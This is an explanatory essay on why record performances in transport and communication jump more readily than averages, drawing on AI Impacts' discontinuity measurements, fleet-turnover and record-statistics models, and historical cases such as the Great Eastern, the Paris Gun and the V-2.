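# Records and typical practice in transport and communication: why the best single performance jumps more readily than the average

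## Two ways to measure progress, and how a jump is measured

A technology's progress can mean the progress of its best example or of what people ordinarily use, and the two can differ widely. The world speed record for jet airplanes, 2,193 mph, has stood since 28 July 1976, when two US Air Force officers set it in a Lockheed SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft. Woolen recounts the flight for the Air Force in *Mission Possible*. Scheduled passenger flights by US airlines averaged about 437 mph in the year to August 2026, about a fifth of the record. That average is the miles flown divided by the airborne hours in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S Air Carrier Traffic Statistics through August 2026*.

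A *record metric* is the best value that any single instance has reached so far, such as the speed of the SR-71 or the longest span of any bridge. It can only rise or stay level, because a later, worse result doesn't change the record. A *typical-practice metric* describes what is usual across many instances or users, such as a fleet average, a median delay or a market price, and it can rise or fall.

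Every record also depends on a rule about what may compete. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 4,519 mph in 1967. The SR-71 holds the official airspeed record at less than half that speed, because the record is limited to aircraft that take off on their own.

*Best regular service* is the best performance an ordinary customer can buy, and it falls between the record and the average. From 1976 to 2003, an air traveller with enough money could fly on Concorde, a supersonic airliner that reached 1,249 mph on a regular route in 1996. When the airlines retired Concorde, the best speed on sale fell back to that of ordinary jets, but the record did not change.

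### What goes into an average

"The average speed of airliners" can mean the average for the aircraft that airlines are buying this year or for all the aircraft they are flying. The average for new vehicles is usually higher than the *fleet average*, the mean over all vehicles in use, and the gap depends on *fleet turnover*, the rate at which new vehicles replace old ones. According to Spencer's *Technology, Economics, and Corporate Strategy in US Air Transportation, 1946-73*, the jets that US airlines introduced in the 1960s could fly at 575 mph, while the "productive speed" of the whole fleet was only a little over 400 mph as late as 1973.

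Old aircraft explain only part of that gap. Aircraft also fly slower on average than they can, because a working day includes climbs, descents and short hops. The DC-3, the main propeller aircraft in the 1946 fleet, had an airspeed of 170 to 180 mph, but Spencer puts the fleet's productive speed that year at 138 mph. Jets have since replaced nearly all propeller airliners, and the 2026 average is still well short of 575 mph. Anyone who compares a new model's top speed with the average speed of a fleet in use therefore needs to separate the effects of age and use before attributing the whole difference to slow turnover.

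An average also depends on how it is weighted. Suppose half the aircraft in a fleet fly at 500 mph for 3,000 hours a year and the other half fly at 300 mph for 1,000 hours. The average speed is 400 mph if each aircraft counts equally, 450 mph if each hour in the air does, and 467 mph if each mile does. An airline could raise the last two figures just by flying its slow aircraft less. The 437 mph figure for US airlines is weighted by hours, because it is total miles divided by total hours.

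Finally, better performance does not always mean lower cost. American Airlines asked for the DC-7, a faster propeller aircraft of the 1950s, to fly coast to coast nonstop. Spencer writes that it was noisier and more expensive to operate than its predecessors. Over the longer run, speed and cost both improved, but by different amounts. Between 1946 and 1973, the fleet's productive speed roughly tripled, while the operating expense of flying one ton of capacity one mile fell from 35.8 to 23.0 cents. Both metrics describe typical practice, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

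### One invention on many metrics

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the whole range with a single machine, the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from their seeds. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop. It collects historical cases of sudden progress because their frequency gives a baseline for how likely AI is to improve abruptly (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015). Its researchers think an abrupt arrival of advanced AI would be more likely to surprise people, shift power on a large scale and be dangerous.

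A new kind of gin, the group points out, might be expected to improve all of the following:

- the cotton a gin can process per minute under perfect laboratory conditions
- the cotton that users gin per day
- the cotton that users gin per worker per day
- the same figure, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries that ginning causes
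- the prevalence of gins
- the value of cotton

One good machine in a workshop is enough to change the top line. The lines about users change only when people buy the machine and run it, and the value of cotton depends on growers, spinners and customers who may never see a gin.

The group then applied this to a real case, Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which popular history credits with transforming the American cotton economy. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* uses a record metric, the best credible claims for pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. Whitney's gin brought 10 to 25 years of progress at once on that metric. The researchers tentatively doubt that there was a large jump in progress when measured by the cost of ginning a given value of cotton.

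They have some reasons for the doubt. Output per person leaves out the price of the machine, the skill it demands, the animals or water that may drive it, and the condition of the fibre, which Whitney's gin damaged. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some producers kept the older foot-powered gin for at least another sixty. National cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path afterwards. This evidence is not conclusive, because the productivity claims are mostly second-hand or third-hand and a bottleneck elsewhere in the industry could have hidden a real gain. Still, the gin looks like a clear step on one line of the list and very little on another.

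AI Impacts also sorts metrics by how close they come to the point of the activity. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is a good quality that falls well short of the purpose. A *performance proxy*, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, approximates the purpose. A *value proxy*, such as the real price of books, approximates the worth of the whole activity with its costs included. This sorting is independent of the distinction between records and typical practice. For example, the price of books could mean the lowest price at which anyone ever sold a book or the average price.

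### Counting a jump in years

To compare a jump in ship size with a jump in message speed, one needs a common unit, and AI Impacts uses years. A *discontinuity* is progress that arrives at once and ahead of trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed:

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

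In the group's example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

In August 1955 the airspeed record stood at 822 mph, and in March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it to 1,132 mph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the earlier rate of progress at 16 mph a year. At that rate, the 310 mph gain would have taken a little over 19 years. Subtracting the seven months between the two flights leaves about 19 years, which is the discontinuity the group reports.

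Because of the subtraction, catching up does not count. If a metric stays flat for a century and then rises to the level people would have expected by then, the discontinuity is zero. Because of the division, even a modest improvement is worth a great many years when the earlier trend is almost flat. In the cotton data before 1747, progress ran at about 0.05 percent a year, and at that rate a doubling of output would count as nearly 1,400 years. A large figure may mean that the new machine was extraordinary, or just that there had been very little progress before it.

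AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years *moderate* and one of at least 100 years *large*, and it calls both *substantial*. A data point can count as a discontinuity only if at least two others come before it, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.

The size of the discontinuity depends heavily on the trend the researcher draws. The group assumes that progress is either linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless the data very clearly show otherwise. It treats a series that does not curve upwards as linear and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. Suppose the metric at 600 had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at that level is also 2 units. The rise to 800 would then equal about 86 years of progress instead of 100, and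 the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to about 81.

That is a mild change, and the result can change much more in real cases. The land speed record contains no discontinuity of more than ten years if a single straight line is fitted to the whole record. It contains four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, if the trend is split into several straight lines. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, the estimated discontinuity is around 400 years on an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years on a hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date.

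Measuring a jump also requires deciding when a new trend begins. AI Impacts does not change its expectations after one fast step, but after two in a row it accepts that progress has sped up and measures later points against the faster rate. For example, airspeed records rose by 129 mph a year from the Fairey Delta 2 until 1965. At that rate, another jump of 310 mph would have equaled less than two and a half years of progress.

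The formula gives a number for any series, even an erratic one, so the group also judges discontinuities by eye. A *robust discontinuity* is one that a researcher judges to depart clearly from a well-established earlier trend. If the earlier data are noisy, sparse or inconsistent, a point that misses the trend line is not very surprising. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives two examples from ancient Egypt. The tallest structures in the world took about seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Grace counts that jump as robust. The pyramid at Meidum, which came next, is also a large discontinuity by the formula, but Grace does not count it as robust because the trend was no longer clear after Djoser. These judgements are not calculated, and another researcher might decide differently. Only 20 of the 88 substantial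 discontinuities in the collection were judged robust.

### Two awkward cases

If a type of ship has only one member, its record equals its average by definition, because the same ship is the largest, the average and the best one on which a passenger can book a cabin. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, comes close to being the only ship of its type. Defining the population by what the ships are for, rather than how they are built, avoids this problem. Among all the ships that carried passengers across oceans in 1860, the *Great Eastern* was the largest and far from average. Any new kind of machine needs the same care, because the average of a new category is at first the average of one or two prototypes.

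The Blue Riband is harder to classify. It was the unofficial title of the passenger liner that had crossed the Atlantic at the highest average speed in regular service. It was a record metric, because a single voyage could win it and the winning speed could only go up. But its holders were working liners that sold tickets to the public, so it was also a close but inexact measure of best regular service. The *Queen Mary* won the title in 1938 at 30.99 knots, while the ship's normal service speed was 28.5. Some early winners had used their sails to gain speed from a following gale, help that no company could promise its passengers.

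So the Blue Riband is best understood as a record with a strict entry rule, which kept it slightly above the best service passengers could buy. It was a poor guide to the speed of a typical liner. In 1909 the *Mauretania* set a westbound record of 26.06 knots, but White Star, a rival that had decided its passengers preferred comfort to saving a day, built its next great liners, the *Olympic* class, for 21.5 knots.

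The speed record for crossing the Atlantic is higher under looser rules about which vessels qualify. The liner *United States* crossed at 35.59 knots in 1952, and no passenger liner has beaten it. The Hales Trophy, a later prize for commercial passenger vessels, went in 1998 to a ferry that crossed at 41.3 knots on its delivery voyage, with no passengers on board. A powerboat, the *Destriero*, had crossed at 53.09 knots in 1992, but it was not a commercial vessel and did not receive the trophy.

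Whether a jump appears at all can depend on what a series counts. AI Impacts' series on transatlantic travel accepts any real system that could, with high probability, have delivered a live person to the other side. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In that series, the flight was a jump of more than a century of progress. It did not affect the Blue Riband, the speed record for liners, which the *Mauretania* held at 26.06 knots until 1929.

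## Why one vehicle can move a maximum but not an average

Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight greatly raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, but the average speed that year hardly changed because almost everyone else still went by ship. With any technology, a single case can set a new maximum but has little effect on an average over many cases.

Let $M$ be the highest speed that any aircraft has reached and $x$ the speed of a new one. If $x$ is greater than $M$, the record rises by $x - M$, no matter how many aircraft are already flying. Otherwise the record stays the same.

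For an average, that number matters a great deal. If $n$ aircraft have an average speed of $\mu$, their speeds add up to $n\mu$. The newcomer brings the total to $n\mu + x$ and the number of aircraft to $n + 1$, so the average changes by

$$\frac{n\mu + x}{n+1} - \mu = \frac{x - \mu}{n+1}$$

Suppose 1,000 aircraft average 300 mph and the fastest of them reaches 500 mph. Someone then builds an aircraft that flies at 1,100 mph. The record rises by 600 mph, while the average rises by 800/1,001, or about 0.8 mph. If the record had been climbing by 10 mph a year and the average by 6 mph a year, the new aircraft adds 60 years of progress to the record and about seven weeks to the average.

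Even 0.8 mph overstates the change, because it counts a prototype as heavily as a working airliner. If each ordinary aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and the prototype flies 30, the average weighted by hours rises by only 0.008 mph. The median is also hard to move, because one extra aircraft shifts the middle of the ranking by half a place, however fast it is.

A single extreme value could in principle move a mean a long way, but one aircraft would have to fly at 10,310 mph to raise this fleet's average by 10 mph. Thirteen aircraft at 1,100 mph would also be enough. Averages of some other quantities are much less stable, because a single firm or patent can be worth thousands of times as much as the typical one.

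### How often records fall, and by how much

The simplest mathematical model of records treats each attempt as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated spins of the same wheel. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the basic result. Each of the first $n$ draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the $n$th draw sets a record is $1/n$. The expected number of records in $n$ draws is therefore

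$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

That comes to about 5 records in 100 draws and 14 in a million, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as ties are impossible. The waits between records also tend to get longer. After a record on the 100th draw, the next 100 draws have an even chance of containing no new record, and the average wait for the next one is infinite.

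The margin by which a new record beats the old one depends on the upper tail of the distribution. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, illustrates this by picking Americans at random and noting the tallest person and the highest earner so far. If the tallest is already 6 feet 6 inches, the next person to beat that height is unlikely to do so by more than 5 percent, and the chance shrinks as the record rises. With incomes, the chance that a new record beats the old one by more than 5 percent stays about the same at every level. US tax data from the early 1990s fit this pattern for incomes from $100,000 to $30 million.

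A distribution with the second property has a Pareto tail. The chance that a draw exceeds $x$ is $(x/D)^{-\alpha}$, where $D$ is the smallest possible value and a lower exponent $\alpha$ makes extreme values more common. Given that a draw beats the current record $M$, the chance that it is more than $c$ times as large is

$$P(X > cM \mid X > M) = \frac{(cM/D)^{-\alpha}}{(M/D)^{-\alpha}} = c^{-\alpha}$$

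The record $M$ cancels out, so the ratio of each new record to the old one follows a Pareto law with the same exponent, starting from 1. These ratios are also independent of one another, so a big jump doesn't make the next one smaller. Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026) use this standard result in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* to measure how heavy a tail is.

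The median ratio is $2^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, half of all new records beat the old one by more than 41 percent. Jones notes that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, which would put the median new record at 1.6 to 4 times the old. These figures can't be applied directly to machines, because patent value and aircraft speed are different quantities, and because a thinner-tailed distribution fits some of the patent data about as well.

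Thinner tails produce smaller jumps. If the tail is exponential, the expected margin is the same number of miles per hour at every level, so it shrinks as a percentage of the record. The constant margin follows from a property that Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, calls lack of memory. If there is a hard upper limit, the margins must eventually shrink towards zero.

A record can also keep rising just because more people are trying, even if the typical attempt is no better than before. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out how fast the best of $K$ draws grows as $K$ rises. It grows like $K^{1/\alpha}$ with a Pareto tail and like $\ln K$ with an exponential tail. Doubling the number of attempts thus multiplies the typical record by $2^{1/\alpha}$ in the Pareto case and adds a fixed amount in the exponential case. The expected average of the draws, if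 finite, doesn't change.

### Machines are not random draws

Real technologies fit this model badly. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) covers 171 series containing 5,278 records, from sprinting and video games to supercomputers, tall buildings and giant pumpkins. Its simulations of independent draws from a fixed distribution resembled almost none of the real series. Technology records improved faster than those in sports, games or biology, and their improvement tended to accelerate. Fifteen researchers did the project in 72 hours, so the collection is hardly representative. But the mismatch appears in nearly all of the series, as anyone who follows computing would expect.

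The simple model leaves out growth in the number of people trying. With such growth, the chance that this year brings a record equals this year's attempts divided by all attempts so far. If the number of attempts grows by a factor $a$ each period, that chance settles at $(a-1)/a$ instead of falling toward zero. Krug describes how the mathematician Yang applied this to the Olympics. Yang estimated that the population of potential athletes grew by 8 percent between Games, which implies a record in a given event at about 7 percent of Games. Athletes broke records much more often than that, so population growth could not be the whole explanation.

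Attempts also get better over time. Suppose each year's result is a steady trend plus an independent random part, so that $X_n = Y_n + cn$, where $c$ is the yearly improvement. The chance of a record again settles at a constant. If the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, a convenient choice, that constant is $1 - e^{-c/b}$, where $b$ measures the spread. If the yearly improvement is a tenth of the spread, about one year in ten brings a record, and if it equals the spread, nearly two years in three do. In this model the record and the average rise at the same long-run rate, so the record is a decent guide to the trend in typical performance, although it can stay unusually far above the average for a while after an exceptionally good result.

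Successive attempts aren't independent either. Four athletes set 48 of the 55 records that Berdahl and colleagues counted in the women's pole vault, and engineers usually start from the last successful design. Jones models this by treating inventions as recipes that combine existing ingredients. With $N$ ingredients there are $2^N$ possible recipes, so 20 ingredients give more than a million. If the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the quality of the best one grows in proportion to $\ln 2^N$, which is $N \ln 2$. If the number of ingredients then grows by 3 percent a year, the best recipe improves by about 3 percent a year, so steady exponential progress doesn't require a Pareto tail.

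With a Pareto tail, a constant flow of large improvements can sustain exponential growth, but with a thin tail improvements are small and growth needs ever more of them. Jones argues that the rising numbers of patents and academic publications are evidence for thin tails. Patent counts are indirect evidence, since patent law and company strategy also affect them. But if Jones is right, ordinary searching should mostly produce small steps, and a very large jump in a record probably has some other cause, such as a new physical principle or an unusually determined sponsor.

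The course record for the New York City Marathon is a poor guide to how the leading runners' times changed as a group. The record fell by 15 percent in the first five years and by only another 5 percent over the next forty. Berdahl and colleagues also looked at the top 100 finishers each year. Their times improved quickly and bunched together in the early 1980s. After 1983 the average time of the top 100 began to rise and the times spread out again, while the record, which can't get worse, continued to fall slowly.

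### Replacement turns a step into a slope

For a new machine to change typical practice, owners have to buy it, and most of them already have a machine that works. Suppose airlines retire a fraction $r$ of their aircraft each year, whatever the age of the aircraft, and always replace them with the new model. In a short time $dt$, a share $r\,dt$ of the fleet switches from the current average speed $A$ to the new speed. The average therefore changes at the rate

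$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,(\text{new} - A)$$

The gap between the fleet and the new model closes in proportion to its size, which gives

$$A(t) = \text{new} + (\text{old} - \text{new})\,e^{-rt}$$

If the old average is 300 mph, a new model averages 550 mph in service, and $r$ is 10 percent a year, the fleet average gains about 24 mph in the first year, 22 in the second and 158 in the first ten. The fleet average takes seven years to close half the gap.

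Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends partly on how often someone measures it. The last column of the table uses AI Impacts' formula and an assumed rise in the fleet average of 6 mph a year before the new model appeared. It shows the discontinuity a researcher would find if the next reading came after the given number of years.

| Years until next reading | Fleet average (mph) | Gain (mph) | Gain in years of earlier progress | Apparent discontinuity (years) |
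|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | 24 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 382 | 82 | 13.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 398 | 98 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 458 | 158 | 26.3 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 516 | 216 | 36.0 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 538 | 238 | 39.6 | 9.6 |

With yearly data there is no discontinuity of ten years or more. The first year is only three years ahead of trend, and each later year is ahead by less, even before the trend is adjusted to the faster pace. With data every ten years, the same fleet appears to jump by about 16 years. With data every thirty years, the discontinuity falls below ten years again, because the fleet has nearly finished changing while the number of elapsed years to subtract has kept growing.

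Turnover spreads the effect of a sudden improvement on the average over many years, but widely spaced data can make this gradual change look sudden. This is a problem for historical work because old averages often survive only for scattered dates. When AI Impacts knows only that progress came between two dates, it records the progress at the later one. That rule is sensible for a record, which often does change on a single day. For an average, a reader needs to know how far apart the readings are before concluding that it jumped.

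Even when a fleet turns over slowly, its average can show a discontinuity if it was barely rising before, because the gain is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the fleet average had been rising by only 1 mph a year, the same first-year gain of 24 mph would be a discontinuity of about 23 years.

The equation also simplifies how fleets behave. If every aircraft lasted exactly ten years and their ages were evenly spread, the average would rise by 25 mph a year for ten years and then stop. The rise usually starts more slowly because factories need time to increase production. A growing fleet changes faster because the additional aircraft are new too. If the fleet grows by 10 percent a year while airlines retire 10 percent of the old aircraft, the share of old aircraft shrinks at 20 percent a year, and the first-year gain is 45 mph instead of 24. Airlines may also fly new aircraft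 for more hours than old ones, which makes an average weighted by hours rise sooner. Jet airliners were introduced and used in such different ways that they need separate treatment.

Because cars stay on the road for many years, both improvements in new vehicles and pauses in improvement take time to affect the whole fleet. Keith, Houston and Naumov (2019), in *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy*, studied a proposal to freeze US efficiency standards for new vehicles from 2020 to 2026. They calculated that a six-year freeze would raise the fuel consumption of the whole fleet until 2040 and beyond.

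Slow turnover explains only part of the gradual change in the average, however. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan estimated that all US vehicles on the road averaged 14 miles per gallon in 1923, 16.9 in 1991 and 17.6 in 2013. They gave slow turnover as one reason for the gradual change, according to The Day's *Researchers say fuel economy in U.S. vehicle fleet has been slow to improve*. Turnover can explain a lag of a decade or two, but owners replaced the entire fleet several times over in those ninety years. Most of the explanation must lie in what people bought and how they used it.

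### When a few actors control the average

The turnover equation assumes that many owners decide separately and that only a few replace their aircraft in any one year. An owner with a large share of the fleet can replace many aircraft at once. If an actor controls a share $w$ of whatever is being averaged and raises the average of that share by $\Delta$, the overall average rises by $w\Delta$. The lone prototype is at the small extreme, with a share of 1/1,001.

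In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the average speed had been rising by 6 mph a year, and a new model is 250 mph faster. An airline with 50 aircraft that replaces them all in one year raises the average by 12.5 mph, which is about one year ahead of trend. An airline with 500 aircraft raises it by 125 mph, a discontinuity of almost 20 years. Reaching the ten-year threshold takes a gain of 66 mph, so about 26 percent of the fleet has to be replaced within the year. This is much easier to arrange through one owner's decision than through many decisions at once. For instance, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for all of its users on the same day.

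Economists use a similar calculation for random ups and downs. Suppose actors have shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of a total, and each one's output fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Actor $i$ contributes a variance of $w_i^2\sigma^2$, and because variances of independent quantities add, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

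If 100 actors vary independently and have equal shares of the total, each share is 0.01, the square root of the sum of the squared shares is 0.1, and the total fluctuates a tenth as much as each actor does. If one actor instead holds half the total and the other 99 divide the rest equally, the square root rises to about 0.50. When each actor's output typically varies by 20 percent, the total varies by 2 percent in the first case and about 10 percent in the second. In the second case, the largest actor accounts for about 99 percent of the variance.

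Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, applied this to whole economies, showing that the fortunes of individual large firms can move national output. The usual view was that firms' fortunes cancel out, so recessions and booms must come from events that affect everyone. If a million equal firms each fluctuated by 12 percent a year, output would vary by only 0.012 percent, far below the roughly 1 percent that economists observe. But firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. If a million firms followed that law exactly, the same 12 percent would make output fluctuate by about 1.1 percent. More generally, Gabaix proves that with $N$ firms, fluctuations in output shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$ when sizes are fairly even, but only like $1/\ln N$ under Zipf's law.

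For the United States in 2008, Gabaix took firms' sales as shares of national output and calculated the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The result was 5.3 percent, which is what about 360 equal firms would give, although the economy had millions of firms. Multiplying it by 12 percent implies that the luck and decisions of single firms alone make productivity vary by about 0.6 percent a year. Standard ways in which an economy amplifies such shocks could bring the variation in output to around 1.7 percent.

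This depends on treating a large firm as one actor. Gabaix argues that if Walmart doubled its number of stores, its percentage ups and downs would not shrink, because the same management decisions would affect the new stores and the old ones. Similarly, when one purchasing department controls an airline's five hundred aircraft, changes to the fleet are much more like the result of one decision than of five hundred separate ones.

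Gabaix also tested the idea year by year, using the growth of the 100 largest US firms after subtracting the growth they had in common. These firm-specific movements accounted for about a third of the variation in the growth of national output. Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's economic growth in 2000. In December 2004 a single $24 billion dividend from Microsoft raised the growth of US personal income, which is a total over the whole population rather than a record, from 0.6 to 3.7 percent. A few firms often matter even more in smaller economies, and di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why small countries have more volatile economies.

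Concentration isn't the only way to move an average suddenly, because actors don't always act independently. If every pair of actors has a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 100 equal actors and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the total fluctuates by $0.71\sigma$, more than it would with one independent actor holding half the market. A jump in fuel prices can make a hundred small airlines slow down in the same month, and a new speed limit can slow millions of drivers at once.

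## How one sponsor can set a record: stunts, prototypes and wartime weapons

One possible cause of a very large jump in a record is a determined sponsor who simply pays for it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A record needs only one success. The machine may break on its next outing, and nobody has to want a second one.
2. Ordinary machines are compromises. A shipping line may want a large ship, but it also wants full holds, cheap repairs and a profit, so it orders a smaller ship than engineers could build.
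3. A sponsor who cares mainly about the record, or about something that comes with it, can give up payload, durability, safety or profit.
4. One sponsor can therefore suddenly take the record to a level that was already feasible but not worth paying for.

Let $M$ be the current record and $F$ the highest level anyone could reach at the time, whatever the cost. A sponsor can raise the record by at most $F - M$, the slack. Suppose ordinary machines hold the record at 100 mph and gain 5 mph a year, while the feasible limit is 180 mph. A sponsor who reaches the limit adds 80 mph to the record in a day. Ordinary machines would take 16 years to match it if they keep improving at the same pace.

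How quickly ordinary machines catch up with a record is a rough test of how it was set. They should take a long time if the sponsor sacrificed everything else to get the record, but catch up quickly if the jump came from a better technology that others can afford. The test isn't perfect, because a record can also stand for decades after people lose interest in it.

The table lists the main cases. The jumps are AI Impacts' estimates, except for the rail figure, which is calculated with the same formula from the records of 1955, 1990 and 2007.

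| Case | Earlier record | New record | Jump (years) | Who paid | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 4,000 tons | 22,990 tons | 416, or 11 on a hyperbola | Private investors | Profit, full holds, easy repairs |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 17 km high | 42.3 km | 227 | German military | Payload, accuracy, barrel life |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 | An aircraft maker, competing for a newspaper's prize | Payload, in exchange for fuel |
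| V-2 rocket, 1942 | 42.3 km high | 85 km | 120 | German military | Accuracy, reuse |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 822 mph | 1,132 mph | 19 | British government | Any use beyond research |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | 288 knots across the Atlantic | about 10,000 knots | about 500 | Soviet government | Quick launching |
| Jet cars, October 1964 | 413 mph | 434, then 469 mph | 12, then 13 | Tyre and oil companies, among others | Any use on a road |
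| French test train, 2007 | 515 km/h | 575 km/h | none | Railway, track owner and train maker | Ticket sales, energy, wear |

### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a leading British engineer of the time, designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. There was never enough traffic to the Far East for such a ship, so its owners put it on the Atlantic, where rival ships were faster. They expected its first American venture to bring in $700,000. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, it brought in $120,000 against overheads of $72,000, while they were paying $5,000 a day in interest.

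The ship's holds were never full. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repair. The owners sold the ship in 1864 after years of losses, and it spent the next decade laying telegraph cables.

The investors clearly gave up a great deal for size, even if they hadn't meant to, but such a ship may not have been feasible for long. HMS *Mersey*, a wooden frigate of 1858, was only 335 feet long, less than half the length of the *Great Eastern*, and the strain opened its seams. Iron removed that limit. In 1860 it also allowed the Royal Navy to build HMS *Warrior*, an armoured warship 77 years ahead of the naval trend in tonnage. Brunel's investors went much further with iron than the Navy did, since the *Great Eastern* had about four times the *Warrior*'s tonnage.

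For decades afterwards, shipbuilders could have copied the *Great Eastern* but didn't. No ship was longer until 1899, none had a higher gross tonnage until 1901, and none could carry more passengers until 1913. Those gaps of 41, 43 and 55 years are good evidence that a ship of that size was possible but not worth paying for.

They also help with the awkward disagreement over how big the jump was. The figure of about 400 years assumes that ships would otherwise have kept growing as slowly as British warships had, since AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general. The figure of 11 years comes from a curve that fits the warships' tonnage well:

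$$\text{tonnage} = (c \cdot \text{year} + d)^{-1/3}$$

With the fitted values of $c$ and $d$, this curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of it, however large the ship was. Ordinary ships actually caught up far sooner than the first trend implies and far later than the second.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measures the jump in ship length by the 41-year wait. The paper suggests that the ship may show how one person who is exploring, or who disregards economic incentives, can cause a sizeable discontinuity. But Sempere noticed the case because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

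### The Paris Gun and the V-2

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away. The shells had to climb high to travel that far, and they reached 42.3 km, although nobody was trying to set an altitude record.

The gun was a poor weapon by ordinary standards. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was accurate enough only to hit a target the size of a city. These weaknesses mattered less because the army wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. That is plausible, but it's a guess, and the Germans dismantled the guns before anyone else could study them.

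The estimate of 227 years is also shakier than it looks. AI Impacts' data run from a balloon at 2,700 metres in 1783 to a German naval gun that fired a shell to about 17,000 metres in 1914, an average gain of 110 metres a year. At that rate, the Paris Gun's extra 25,300 metres would have taken 231 years, and only four had passed. (Grace's summary puts the naval gun's height at about one mile, which doesn't match the calculation.)

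But small unmanned balloons had already gone much higher than the naval gun's shell. Weather observers in many countries regularly sent up sounding balloons, which carried instruments into the upper air. A photograph held by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, shows the launch of balloons that reached 23,870 metres in July 1913. *Twenty-Three Miles High*, a September 1914 article in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, reported that a balloon from the observatory at Pavia in Italy had recently reached 37,000 metres. It gave the previous best as 30,400 metres, over South Dakota in 1910.

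If the Pavia figure is right, the Paris Gun raised the record for all man-made objects by only 5,300 metres. That is a discontinuity of about 17 years measured against a straight line from 1783 to the Pavia flight, but only about two years measured against the faster progress of sounding balloons since 1893, when they reached about 15,000 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) acknowledges that unrecorded progress between 1893 and 1918 might have made the gun's jump insubstantial. The gun still fired far higher than other guns.

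The Treaty of Versailles then banned Germany from having such guns, and in the 1930s the German army turned to rockets as a replacement. The V-2 reached 85 km in a 1942 test and 174.6 km in a 1944 test. The formula gives discontinuities of 120 and 11 years, but Grace doesn't consider either robust, because the Paris Gun had already made the trend unclear. Adding the sounding balloons would shrink the larger jump too, because they would make the earlier trend steeper.

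Germany built several thousand V-2s, many of them with the forced labour of concentration-camp prisoners, and fired about three thousand at London, Antwerp and other targets, so the rocket is a bad example of a one-off. The record still needed only one success, since a single vertical test flight took the V-2 into space. But the V-2 also shows that a government that controls an entire arsenal can set a record with a prototype and then change its typical weapon too, if it is willing to keep paying.

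A sponsor's aims determine which record advances. Two Americans reached 22 km in a balloon in 1935, and nobody went higher until 1951, although German rockets quadrupled the altitude record for objects in that period. The separate record for aircraft did not rise between 1938 and 1948. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), the likely reason is that the Second World War drew research into work that governments considered more urgent.

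### Records with many competitors

When several teams want the same record, each has a reason to exploit any slack before the others do, so the record should stay close to the feasible limit. Airspeed fits this pattern well. Pilots raised the official record about sixty times between 1903 and 1955, by an average of roughly 14 mph. In the whole series up to 1976, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, the 19-year jump of the Fairey Delta 2.

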